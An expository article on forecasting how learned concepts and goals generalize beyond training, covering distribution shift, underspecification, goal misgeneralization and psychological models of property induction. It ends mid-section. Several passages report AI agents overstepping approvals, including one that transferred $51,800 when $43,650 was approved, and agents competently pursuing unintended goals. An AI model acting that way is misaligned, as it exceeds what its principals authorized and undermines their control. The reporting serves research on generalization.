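# Predicting how learned concepts and goals generalize from the overlap between training and deployment

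## What it means for a concept or goal to carry over to new situations

Generalization means applying what was learned from one set of cases to cases outside that set. A child who has met a few dogs calls an unfamiliar breed a dog, and a spam filter trained on last year's mail sorts this year's. Psychologists have studied generalization in humans for decades. In artificial intelligence it is also a practical problem, because developers choose the cases a system learns from but not the situations it encounters after release, and they want to predict what it will do in them.

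Most proposed forecasts of generalization start from the overlap between training situations and later ones. A concept or a goal may carry over to the later situations or fail to. A concept is the rule or representation a learner uses to decide which cases belong together. A goal is the outcome a trained system competently pursues, which may differ from the outcome its training rewarded.

### Training, deployment and the gap between them

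Modern AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of development. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a specific dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images, to improve performance in that domain. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for desirable outputs and a penalty for undesirable ones. Deployment is the release of the finished system for its intended use.

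An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source or range as the training data, and out of distribution if it does not. Standard theory assumes that training and test examples share a source. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, calls this assumption a contract, and one that deployment often breaks. Write P for the distribution of training cases and Q for the distribution of cases in deployment. The error a system makes in use then splits into parts:

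error on Q = measured training error + (error on P − measured training error) + (error on Q − error on P)

Classical theory bounds the first bracket, which tends to shrink as the training sample grows. More data from P does not directly shrink the second bracket, whose size depends on how Q relates to P. Without some relation between P and Q, low error in training implies nothing about error in deployment.

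The label "out of distribution" covers very different cases. A familiar form printed in a new typeface and one filled in fraudulently may both lie outside the training data, but nobody would expect a system to handle them equally well. To predict how a system will generalize, we therefore have to specify how the new case differs from the training data.

### Features, structure and an invoice

It is useful to distinguish a situation's low-level features from its abstract structure. Low-level features are those anyone can observe directly, such as colour, shape, wording and format. Abstract structure consists of the relations, roles and category memberships that organise those features.

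Suppose a company trains an assistant to pay invoices that a manager has approved. In the training records, which hold thousands of invoices, those with a manager's name in the approval box were paid and those with an empty box were not. One of the managers also bills the company for consulting, and until now a colleague has always approved those bills. After deployment, an invoice arrives from this manager with the usual layout, a typical amount, and the manager's own name in the approval box. Everything on the page has appeared in training, including that name as approver and as payee, but the approver and payee have never before been the same person.

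The Washington State Auditor's Office's *How to segregate duties to help comply with federal grant rules* recommends that a second person review grant reports, both to catch errors and to limit how much of the process any one person controls. The same reasoning applies to payments, where an approval is useful because it comes from someone else.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of case.

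| | Familiar structure: approver and payee differ | New structure: the approver is the payee |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar features: usual layout and wording | An ordinary invoice like those in the training records | The identical-looking invoice that the manager approved for their own payment |
| New features: unfamiliar layout, wording or language | A first invoice from a foreign supplier, approved by a manager with no stake in it | A chat message asking for reimbursement, sent and approved by the same manager |

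The top right cell is the most dangerous because there is no visible sign of a problem. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) illustrates how much results can differ between cells. It presents a model that computes rewards for a robot from images and a written description of the task. Rewording the description, a change of features, lowered the model's accuracy on pairwise comparisons by 0.002. When a model trained on opening a drawer had to judge the closing of one, its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about the level of guessing, although a second measure, a rank correlation, fell only from 0.82 to 0.47. The rewording result slightly overstates the model's ability to generalize, because its training had already included many paraphrases. Still, the model lost far more accuracy on closing a drawer, even though it looks much like opening one.

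Invoices are also ordinary work for current AI agents, systems that act through software with little supervision. One task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026) requires an agent to match six supplier invoices line by line against purchase orders and goods receipts, and to post only those that match fully. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models in simulated banks where an approval covers one particular action and one amount. Among the attempts on nine tasks in which the model carried out the action, Gemini 4 Argon acted without approval or outside the approved amount in 17 of 64, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In one attempt, Gemini looked up a revised request that was still pending and transferred $51,800 when only $43,650 was approved.

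Strong models still make mistakes about approval as a relation between a person, an action and an amount. It is harder to say whether these mistakes are failures to generalize, because developers publish little about their training data and outsiders cannot tell which approval cases the models had already seen in training.

### Several rules, one set of training cases

What will the invoice assistant do with the self-approved bill? The training records do not settle it. At least three rules fit them perfectly.

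| Rule the assistant may have learned | Training invoices | New layout, independent approver | Usual layout, approver is payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay what looks like the invoices paid before | All correct | Holds | Pays |
| Pay what any manager has approved | All correct | Pays | Pays |
| Pay what a manager other than the payee has approved | All correct | Pays | Holds |

The company wants the third rule. Its own description of the task, awkwardly, is the second.

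*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that infinitely many functions can match the training data and differ elsewhere. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 270 small networks built like language models, trained to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. Under a counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under a nesting rule, closing brackets must also never outnumber opening ones at any point, reading from the left. Each of the million training strings satisfied both rules or neither, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same sort. The researchers then tested the networks on strings that satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule, the simplest being ")(".

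On unfamiliar inputs, the networks split into three clusters. One followed the counting rule, another followed the nesting rule, and a small third cluster accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. The third result is odd because that rule fails on half of the invalid training strings, which these networks had classified almost perfectly. They used a cruder rule on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and observing their behaviour in training would not have revealed this.

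Network design explained part of the split. Networks with a single layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on training settings and the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its data. The seed alone can matter a good deal. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of different seeds to train networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some networks able to add the longer numbers and others mostly unable to.

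D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had earlier named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They found that models differing only in random seed behaved differently under stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. They distinguished this from the more familiar problem of training data that actively favour a bad rule. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, because ink was correlated with cancer in those photographs and using it improved accuracy on them.

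Someone who studied the data carefully could have predicted the ink failure without knowing anything about the model. In the bracket example, the data leave the choice open, so the forecaster also has to know something about the model.

### When competence survives and the goal does not

Goals can be ambiguous in the same way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that two goals can produce indistinguishable behaviour throughout training but different behaviour out of distribution. However, a goal that generalizes wrongly causes a different kind of harm from a concept that fails to generalize.

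*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that fails in two ways. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it could learn by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map, where its score would have stayed near zero. When they left the view alone but replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully past every obstacle, but it followed the new partner and collected repeated penalties, even though it could see them. Training had rewarded only the correct order, but following the partner had earned just as much reward because the expert visited the spheres in that order.

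Shah and colleagues call the second failure goal misgeneralization. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and its behaviour there must fit some other goal but not the intended one. The definition doesn't require an inner desire, or even an internal representation of the goal. The best-known case is probably the game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level, past the coin it was meant to collect.

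Their provisional test for capability is whether a little tuning or a change of prompt quickly produces good performance. If the invoice assistant cannot match the name in the approval box to the name on the bill even after some tuning or prompting, its concept of approval has failed to carry over. If one sentence of instruction is enough to make it hold every self-approved invoice, it already had the ability and was competently pursuing something like "pay whatever carries a manager's name". The invoice is paid in both cases, but the remedies and risks differ. A more capable assistant would be less likely to make the first mistake and would make the second more efficiently.

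### Similarity, coverage and inductive bias

Similarity is a matter of degree, and it depends on which features are compared. A self-approved invoice can be nearly identical to earlier invoices in layout and wording but unlike any of them in how the people involved are related. A forecaster who uses similarity to predict how a learner will treat the new invoice is therefore already guessing which features the learner uses. Predictions based on surface similarity can also miss some effects entirely. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in conversations that look nothing like that task.

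Coverage is how well the observed cases represent the full range of cases a conclusion is meant to apply to. Shah and colleagues give an example from a grid-world game in which an agent earns reward for apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. The game and the reward stayed the same, but longer training episodes exposed agents to a wider range of situations. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, they kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, even though the monsters were often all dead by the later steps. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

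Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to learn some generalizations rather than others that fit the training data equally well. It comes from the network's design, the training algorithm, the order of the data and other factors. In the bracket experiment, depth was one source.

Broader training coverage can make generalization depend less on the assistant's bias toward particular rules. If the company adds a few hundred self-approved invoices to the training set, all of them held, the first two rules no longer fit, and it matters less which rule the assistant would have favoured. Bias still determines how the assistant handles cases the training data doesn't cover, and systems in open use will encounter some of these.

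### What a successful prediction must do

A prediction of how a model will generalise has to rely on information available before anyone has seen the behaviour. AISI argues in its agenda that most current accounts of out-of-distribution failures in language models only explain the failure afterwards (the model "latched onto a brittle shortcut") and could not have predicted it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict what an agent will pursue in new environments from only the sequence of tasks on which it trained.

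A prediction should also beat a simple baseline. For Brown and Young's agents, the baseline is that they will pursue whichever goal they trained on last. For the invoice assistant, it might be that the assistant will treat a new invoice like the most similar old one. Li and colleagues predicted which bracket rule a network would follow by examining its attention patterns, which show the symbols it weighs most heavily, on familiar strings only. Since a network's depth and training settings already give a good hint, they checked whether the attention patterns improved on predictions from those settings, and found that they did. They note that the result comes from toy tasks with known rules, and they expect it to be harder to repeat in large models.

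The hardest requirement is that the method work on kinds of shift that were not used to build it. *Divergent Paths* (2026) shows that a predictor can meet this requirement for new agents but not for new benchmarks. The predictor is trained on records of AI agents at work to separate successful attempts from failed ones. On agents outside its training pool, it scored 0.795 on average when trained on one model's records and 0.835 when trained on two, compared with about 0.86 for agents in the pool. On new benchmarks, it did no better than an encoder without this training, and sometimes worse, no matter how many other benchmarks were in the training pool.

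Published work often does not make this distinction clear. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of research on forecasting faults in machinery, found that studies seldom separate held-out conditions within the range of the training data from conditions that are new in kind, and almost never test the second directly. It also warns that when methods train on simulated data from a wider range of operating conditions, some of their apparent gain in generalization comes from better coverage. Researchers need to control for coverage to separate this effect from better generalization.

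## How similarity and coverage predict human inductive inference

Psychologists used a deliberately simple task, called property induction, to develop formulas for predicting how people generalize. A participant learns that one or more categories have an unfamiliar property and then judges whether another category has it too. When told that robins have sesamoid bones, most people think it fairly likely that sparrows have them and much less likely that whales do. The facts given are the premises and the claim to be judged is the conclusion. Together they form an argument, which is strong if the premises make the conclusion believable.

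Experimenters deliberately choose an unfamiliar property. Few people know which animals have sesamoid bones, so participants cannot recall the answer and must rely mostly on how the animals are related. Many experimenters simply write "property P".

### Similarity and typicality

Rips (1975), in *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, ran three experiments with 404 undergraduates. The students read that every member of one species had a new disease, and estimated what proportion of each of several other species had it. Heit (2000) explains in *Properties of inductive reasoning* that Rips chose animals whose similarities had already been mapped, with similar animals close together. Two distances on this map predicted the estimates. Students gave higher estimates when the two species were closer together, so they generalized more readily from rabbits to dogs than from rabbits to bears.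 They also gave higher estimates when the diseased species was closer to the centre of its category, which means it was more typical. For example, they thought a disease of bluejays was more likely than a disease of geese to affect other birds. The typicality of the species whose risk they were estimating made no detectable difference.

*Inductive judgments about natural categories* offers the explanation that people who know nothing about a property assume it is distributed like the properties they do know. A typical species shares many of its known properties with the rest of its category, so it probably shares the unknown one as well.

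That account covers a single premise. With several premises, a forecaster also needs a rule for combining them. Adding up their separate strengths doesn't work, because two very similar animals provide little more evidence than one.

### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson, Smith and colleagues proposed such a rule in *Category-based induction* (1990). In their similarity-coverage model, the strength of an argument is a weighted average of two quantities:

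strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity here means the similarity between the conclusion category and whichever premise category is most like it. To compute coverage, first find the smallest familiar category that contains all the premises and the conclusion. For robins and hawks, that is birds. Then go through the members of that category one by one, and for each of them note its similarity to whichever premise is most like it. Coverage is the average of these numbers. Written out for a set of premises P, a conclusion c and a category with members m₁ to mₙ, the formula is

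strength(P → c) = α · max sim(p, c) + (1 − α) · (1/n) · [max sim(p, m₁) + … + max sim(p, mₙ)]

where each maximum is taken over the premises p in P. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is the only free parameter.

Because the model uses the maximum similarity, a premise contributes only where it is the closest match, so a second premise that resembles the first adds almost nothing. The second premise also can't weaken the inference, as long as it comes from the same category.

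If an argument's conclusion is about the whole category, as in "all birds have property P", the similarity term drops out and the argument's strength equals its coverage. Psychologists call these arguments general, and they call arguments specific when the conclusion is about another member of the category, such as hawks.

Suppose there were only four kinds of bird, with the following similarities. The numbers are invented.

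| | Robin | Sparrow | Hawk | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hawk | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Penguin | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Which is stronger evidence that all birds have a property, that robins and sparrows have it or that robins and penguins have it? For each pair, we measure every bird's similarity to both members and keep the higher value.

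| Bird to be covered | Robin alone | Robin and sparrow | Robin and penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Hawk | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Penguin | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Coverage (average) | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.875 |

Robin and penguin are a much stronger pair of premises than robin and sparrow, even though sparrow has higher coverage by itself (0.675) than penguin (0.50). Once we know about robins, learning about sparrows improves only the match for sparrows, which was already 0.9, while learning about penguins improves the lowest match. Heit makes the general point that the most convincing single cases need not form the most convincing set.

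### What the formula predicts

This example reproduces several effects that Osherson and colleagues described in people. Robin supports "all birds" better than penguin does (0.70 versus 0.50), which is the typicality effect Rips found. Robin and penguin together support it better than robin and sparrow do. This is the diversity effect, in which varied evidence supports a broad conclusion better than uniform evidence does.

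The formula also predicts that swapping the premise and conclusion weakens some arguments. Robins and penguins have a similarity of 0.3 in either direction, but robins cover the category better. With α at 0.5, the argument from robins to penguins has a strength of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.50, while the argument from penguins to robins has a strength of only 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.40. Carey found a large asymmetry of this kind in young children, who projected an unfamiliar organ from humans to dogs much more readily than from dogs to humans. In adults, the effect depends on how the question is asked. When Osherson and colleagues asked people to choose between "mice, therefore bats" and "bats, therefore mice", the answers split evenly. Participants reliably preferred the first only after the researchers mixed the pair in with others and said that one argument is always at least slightly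 better.

Similarity and coverage also predict an error in people's reasoning. The argument from robins to all birds scores 0.70, and the argument from robins to penguins scores 0.50. But if all birds have the property, then penguins do, so the conclusion about all birds cannot be more probable than the one about penguins. Osherson and colleagues found that people often make this error, and named it the inclusion fallacy.

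Perhaps the most surprising prediction is that an extra premise can weaken an argument, which psychologists call non-monotonicity. For example, the argument that bees have a property because flies have it becomes weaker when we add that orangutans have it too. The similarity term does not change, because flies are still the closest match to bees. But the smallest category that contains all three species is animals rather than insects, and flies and orangutans cover the animals badly. If flies and bees have a similarity of 0.8, and coverage falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the strength of the argument drops from 0.70 to 0.55. Intuitively, a property shared by flies and orangutans probably has nothing to do with being an insect.

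All of these numbers depend on the similarities fed into the formula, which have to come from outside the model. Osherson and colleagues used people's ratings. An experiment by Gelman and Markman that Heit describes suggests that ratings of outward appearance would have worked poorly. A blackbird looks more like a bat than like a flamingo, for example. But children as young as four preferred to generalize unfamiliar internal properties between animals of the same category, even when another pair looked more alike. As in the self-approved invoice example, applying the formula requires knowing beforehand which similarities the learner uses.

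### Tests on mammals, birds and vehicles

Osherson and colleagues asked participants to rank the arguments in each of two sets about mammals by strength. One set had 36 specific arguments, each with two premises and a conclusion about horses, such as "cows and chimps, therefore horses". The other had 45 general arguments, each with three premises and a conclusion about all mammals, such as "horses, cows and mice, therefore all mammals". The general set tests coverage more cleanly because the similarity term drops out for those arguments.

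Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, repeated part of this work on a larger scale. They first had 40 people rate the original 36 arguments about horses one at a time, and the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the order from 1990. That is respectable, but it also indicates how much noise there is in the judgements that any formula has to predict. They then collected ratings from 610 people on 1,168 new arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. To predict these ratings, they applied the similarity-coverage formula, with α fixed at 0.5, to similarity judgements that other researchers had gathered years earlier. The formula did best overall of the five predictors they compared, and the other four used language models.

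The coverage half of the model has less support than the similarity half. Coverage by several premises matters most in general arguments with more than one premise, and participants agreed so little on those arguments that Han and colleagues chose not to interpret differences between predictors.

A second experiment contradicted the model. Each of 110 people judged which argument was stronger in each of 66 pairs, drawn from a pool of 792. For most effects, including diversity, Han and colleagues had used the formula to pick the pairs with the largest predicted difference in strength between the two arguments. Even so, participants showed no diversity effect, and in two of the six sets of diversity pairs they significantly preferred the argument with the more uniform premises.

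Han and colleagues found no obvious flaw in their materials. They suggest that people who had just seen hundreds of animals and vehicles no longer noticed the small differences within a pair. They also cite work in which kindergarteners showed the effects of similarity and typicality but not of diversity, and other researchers have found exceptions to the diversity effect among adults. Someone using the formula to predict these people's choices would have done well on similarity and typicality, but would have been wrong about diversity in exactly the cases where its prediction was clearest.

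### A rival model without categories

The similarity-coverage model assumes that people have a store of categories and can find the smallest one that fits. Sloman proposed a model that does not assume this. Sloman and Wisniewski (1992), in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, describe it as a small network with one input for each feature an animal can have and one output for the unfamiliar property. As *A Relevance Theory of Induction* points out, the network does not distinguish levels of categorization. It represents robins, birds and animals all as lists of features.

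The network reads the premises first. Each one strengthens the connections between its features and the property, according to the rule

new weight of feature i = old weight + (1 − old weight) × (1 − a(P)) × fᵢ(P)

where fᵢ(P) is the value of feature i for the premise category P, and a(P) is how strongly the network already responds to P. The first premise finds all weights at zero, so its features are copied straight into them. A later premise changes less the more its features overlap with earlier ones. The strength of the argument is then the network's response to the conclusion category C:

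strength = (W · F(C)) / |F(C)|²

Here W is the list of weights, F(C) is the feature list of C, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The divisor is the sum of C's squared feature values. If there is one premise and every feature is either present or absent, the ratio is the share of the conclusion's features that the premise also has.

Suppose robins have four features (feathers, flight, song, a diet of worms) and hawks have five (feathers, flight, talons, a hooked beak, a diet of mice). They share two, so the argument from robins to hawks has a strength of 2/5, or 0.4, and the argument from hawks to robins has a strength of 2/4, or 0.5. This model also produces an asymmetry, but from a different source, because an argument is stronger when people know less about the category in its conclusion. For example, Sloman and Wisniewski note that people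 often find "tigers, therefore buffaloes" stronger than the reverse, and buffaloes do have the smaller total in people's feature ratings.

The model accounts for 11 of 12 known effects by the researchers' count. After they adjusted one parameter, a cutoff below which feature ratings counted as zero, its predictions correlated with human judgements at 0.96, 0.97, 0.59, 0.83 and 0.77 on five data sets.

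In the twelfth effect, an extra premise weakens an argument. On average, introductory psychology students preferred the argument from flies to bees over the argument from flies and aardvarks to bees. Sloman's network cannot reproduce this because a new premise can never lower its weights. The similarity-coverage model predicts the students' preference, since adding aardvarks widens the category from insects to animals. Sloman and Wisniewski suggest letting weights decay a little with each update, which would weaken the weights on the features of flies when the aardvark premise was added.

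The feature model does better in another case, where the premise that penguins have a property is added to the argument "robins have it, therefore sparrows do." In the four-bird example, adding penguins leaves the similarity term at 0.9 but raises coverage from 0.70 to 0.875, so the argument's strength in the similarity-coverage model rises from 0.80 to 0.89. That increase seems wrong, because penguins share almost no features with sparrows that robins don't. In Sloman's network, adding penguins has almost no effect, and Sloman and Wisniewski report that people also give such premises little weight, an effect they call feature exclusion. The similarity-coverage model gives too high a strength because it counts coverage of the whole category even when the conclusion is about one member.

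Similarity also predicts inferences about properties people know something about. Sloman and Wisniewski asked 48 students about familiar properties, some easy to explain, such as being prone to heat stroke, and others not, such as hating salted peanuts. After controlling for how likely students had found each conclusion beforehand, similarity between the animals correlated with the strength of the argument at 0.40 for the explainable properties and 0.43 for the others.

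### Language models given the same arguments

Han and colleagues gave their 792 pairs of arguments to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 did poorly, and its choices often depended on which argument came first. GPT-4's choices were much closer to people's. The table shows the number of domains (mammals, birds and vehicles) in which each effect was statistically significant.

| Effect | People | GPT-4 |
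|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Typicality | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Narrower conclusions are stronger | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A further premise from the same category helps, general arguments | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, specific arguments | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Diversity, general arguments | 0 of 3, reversed in 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Diversity, specific arguments | 0 of 3, reversed in 1 | 0 of 3 |
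| A premise from outside the category hurts, general arguments | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| The same, specific arguments | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3, reversed in 3 |
| Asymmetry | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Inclusion fallacy | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3, reversed in 1 |

GPT-4 differed most clearly from people on arguments like the one about flies, orangutans and bees. It preferred the version with the extra animal in all three domains, often explaining in its written reasoning that more examples make a conclusion stronger. Han and colleagues think people tacitly ask why someone mentioned those premises, a habit that Bayesian accounts of induction formalize. Someone trying to make a helpful point about bees would not bring up orangutans. It is debatable whether GPT-4 was wrong here, and Han and colleagues grant that a model may differ from people because it reasons better. They also tried four wordings of the instructions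 on GPT-4 and reported only the most successful, which makes its results look somewhat better than they should. Both models are now more than three years old, so the table is a poor guide to current models.

Han and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the animals and vehicles were. Its ratings correlated with human similarity ratings at above 0.6 in all three domains. The similarity-coverage formula, applied to these ratings, matched human judgements of specific arguments better than GPT-4's own judgements did in three of six sets, and worse in two. For single-premise arguments about all mammals, GPT-4's own ratings of argument strength were unrelated to people's, and the formula improved on them. GPT-4 apparently had usable knowledge of which things are similar but did not always apply it when judging an argument. This complicates forecasting a model's inferences from its similarity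 ratings, because the inferences can differ from what those ratings predict.

### Intervening on a model's activations

A model's answers can correlate with similarity even if similarity doesn't produce them. Animals of the same category tend to be similar, so a model that used only a stored list of categories would show much the same correlation. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tried to separate the effects of similarity and category membership in four models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

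They asked questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. Half of their 4,032 pairs matched a category with one of its members, and half matched it with a non-member. They deliberately included hard cases such as bees, which people judge to be very similar to birds. The models' answers fit the category, yes for members and no for non-members, in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. The models were also more likely to answer yes when the two things were similar. On average, though, they favoured yes for members even when similarity was low, and seldom did so for non-members even when it was high. Membership mostly determined the answer, and similarity affected its confidence.

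Rodriguez and colleagues then intervened on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a question. Using a method called distributed alignment search, they looked for a part of the activations that encodes the judgement "B is a kind of A". To test whether they had found it, they replaced that part's values during one question with its values from another. For example, a question about birds and orchids, to which the answer should be no, could receive values from a question about birds and robins. If that part encodes the judgement, the answer should change to yes. On a balanced mixture of pairs, the replacement had the predicted effect 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The method worked less well when the researchers trained it to produce two irrelevant words instead of yes and no, which suggests that it had found something in the models and had not merely learned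 to force an output.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested the same part of the activations only on members with low similarity to their category and non-members with high similarity to it. If this part carried only category membership, the success rate should have stayed the same. It fell from 80–85 per cent to 63–67 per cent when similarity was measured from people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. It fell by only three to five percentage points when similarity was measured from the way words are used in text.

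So the activations that determine these answers carry both similarity and membership, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the two are entangled. How much similarity contributes by itself is less clear. The experiment did not vary similarity while holding membership fixed, and the models' own answers were already less reliable on the awkward pairs, which would make transplants less successful anyway. The questions also went from a category to its members, so knowing that robins are birds is enough to answer them. Similarity can matter more when reasoning from robins to sparrows, as Rips's students had to.

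### Properties learned in training

In all these tests, the premises were in the prompt. Predicting how training will generalize raises a different question: if a model learns during training that one thing has a property, will it extend that property to similar things?

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree with three levels of branching. The training text never described the tree, which could be inferred only from the entities' nonsense properties, because entities on the same branch shared more of them. Sentences stating these properties made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the text used for continued pre-training of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One further property appeared with only one entity. The researchers then measured the probability the model assigned to that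 property for the entity's nearest sibling, and compared it with the probability of properties that had appeared only with more distant entities.

The sibling had the advantage. Since the names were meaningless, the models could have learned which entities belong together only from the properties they shared. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the text, the advantage disappeared. The models' behavior is close to the assumption Rips attributed to people, that an unknown property follows the distribution of known ones, and it came only from learning to predict the next word. A standard clustering method also recovered the tree from the models' activations, perfectly for a model with a billion parameters and almost perfectly for a much smaller one. The evidence from activations is correlational, because the researchers did not alter them to see whether the inferences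 changed.

This is encouraging because a forecaster could determine the relevant similarity from the training data before any test. But the strength of the effect varied with things the tree does not capture. Models with more ordinary pre-training beforehand generalized more strongly along the tree, while larger models given the same data generalized less. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that a large model can memorize each fact separately and so has less need to group the entities, and they found that larger models memorized the facts faster. The grouping also faded once the sentences stopped appearing in training.

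Coverage remains untested in this setting, because each property used to measure generalization appeared with only one entity. A direct test of the diversity effect in training would compare a model that learns a fact about two dissimilar entities with one that learns it about two siblings, to see whether the first extends the fact further. The eight entities also formed a regular tree with no exceptions, which real categories seldom do.

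Examples in a prompt can override what a model learned in training. In a further experiment, Sobotka and colleagues trained models to group one entity with a second, then gave them prompts whose examples grouped it with a third. With enough of these examples, the models extended new properties more readily to the third entity than to the second. A forecast based on similarities in the training data would have predicted the opposite.

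## How the property and background knowledge change which similarities count

Whether moose or salmon are more likely to share a property with bears depends on the property. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, point out that if bears have an unfamiliar kind of bone, moose seem more likely than salmon to have it, because they are biologically closer to bears. If bears have a disease, salmon may seem more likely to have it, since the bears could have caught it by eating salmon. A single measure of similarity can't give both answers. Similarly, two invoices with the same layout probably have the total in the same place, but the layout doesn't show whether the company should pay them.

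### When appearance and category disagree

Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, showed four-year-olds sets of three pictures, such as a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked much more like the dolphin. The experimenter named each picture, calling the shark a fish, and explained that the tropical fish breathes underwater while the dolphin comes up for air. The child had to decide how the shark breathes. To check the pictures, the researchers had 18 undergraduates rate how alike each pair looked on a scale from 1 to 7. The lookalike pairs averaged 5.49, and the same-category pairs averaged 2.46.

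Over 20 such sets, the children chose by category 68 per cent of the time. Children who saw only the third picture and heard no facts were right 53 per cent of the time, which is about chance, so the first group had not simply known the answers. When the experimenter changed the name of the third picture to agree with its appearance, the rate of choosing by category rose from 68 to 88 per cent. Adults who learned more technical facts about the same pictures chose by category 86 per cent of the time, so appearance occasionally misled them too.

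When Gelman and Markman asked about properties that depend on physical form, such as weight, the children no longer preferred the category, and 49 per cent of their choices followed it. Of the 20 children, four consistently went by appearance, four consistently went by category, and twelve did neither. By age four, some children apparently used different similarities for weight and for breathing, while others relied on the category even where it was a poor guide.

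The children might only have been matching words, since the experimenter had called both animals "fish". Gelman and Markman therefore ran a version with synonyms or related words, such as "puppy" and "baby dog", and children still chose by category 63 per cent of the time. But children this age don't always generalize by category. In a later experiment with artificial categories, four- and five-year-olds who could easily sort the items by category still extended new properties by appearance.

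### Anatomy, behaviour and position on a scale

Heit and Rubinstein found in 1994 that the similarities adults rely on also depend on the property. Undergraduates extended an unfamiliar anatomical fact to hawks more readily from sparrows than from tigers. They extended a behavioural fact more readily from tigers, which are predators like hawks. Heit and Rubinstein had collected separate ratings of anatomical and behavioural similarity. The two can differ, as with whales, which are more like bears in anatomy but more like tuna in behaviour. According to *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, behavioural similarity influenced inferences about behaviour more than inferences about physiology.

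Sometimes a less similar example supports a stronger inference. Elephants are more like rhinos than squirrels, but if squirrels have skin tougher than most synthetic fibres, elephants almost certainly do too, while the same fact about rhinos is weaker evidence. Kemp and Tenenbaum call this a threshold property because an animal has it if it lies beyond some point on a familiar scale. Learning that an unlikely animal has the property suggests that the threshold is lower than we thought, which makes the property more probable for every animal.

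### Relevance theory and the exceptions to diversity

Background knowledge also interferes with the diversity effect, the usual preference for varied evidence. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* reviews several studies of people who know the relevant animals or plants well. Itza' Maya participants reasoning about local mammals showed either no diversity effect or a reversed one. Taxonomists reasoning about trees did show the effect, but park maintenance workers chose the more diverse evidence less often than chance. The tree experts often thought instead about how widely people plant a species or how easily it gets diseases.

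One tree expert was told that river birches get one disease and white oaks get another, and was asked which disease was more likely to affect all trees. He chose the birches' disease because birches are very susceptible. When the next question involved gingkos, he chose their disease because gingkos are so resistant that any disease they get must be powerful. He worried that he had contradicted himself, but both answers are sensible, and in each he used the most relevant thing he knew about the tree.

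Relevance theory generalizes from cases like this. It assumes that people expect the premises to be informative, so they look for a reason someone would mention them. If skunks have property X, the property might have to do with stripes or with smell. Stripes become the likely basis if the conclusion is that zebras have X, and smell does if the conclusion is about onions. A premise is more relevant the more it lets people conclude and the less effort this takes.

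To test the theory, the researchers had 204 students in the United States, Australia and Belgium rate arguments from 1 (weak) to 9 (strong). The table gives one example of each predicted effect and the mean ratings over all the arguments of that type.

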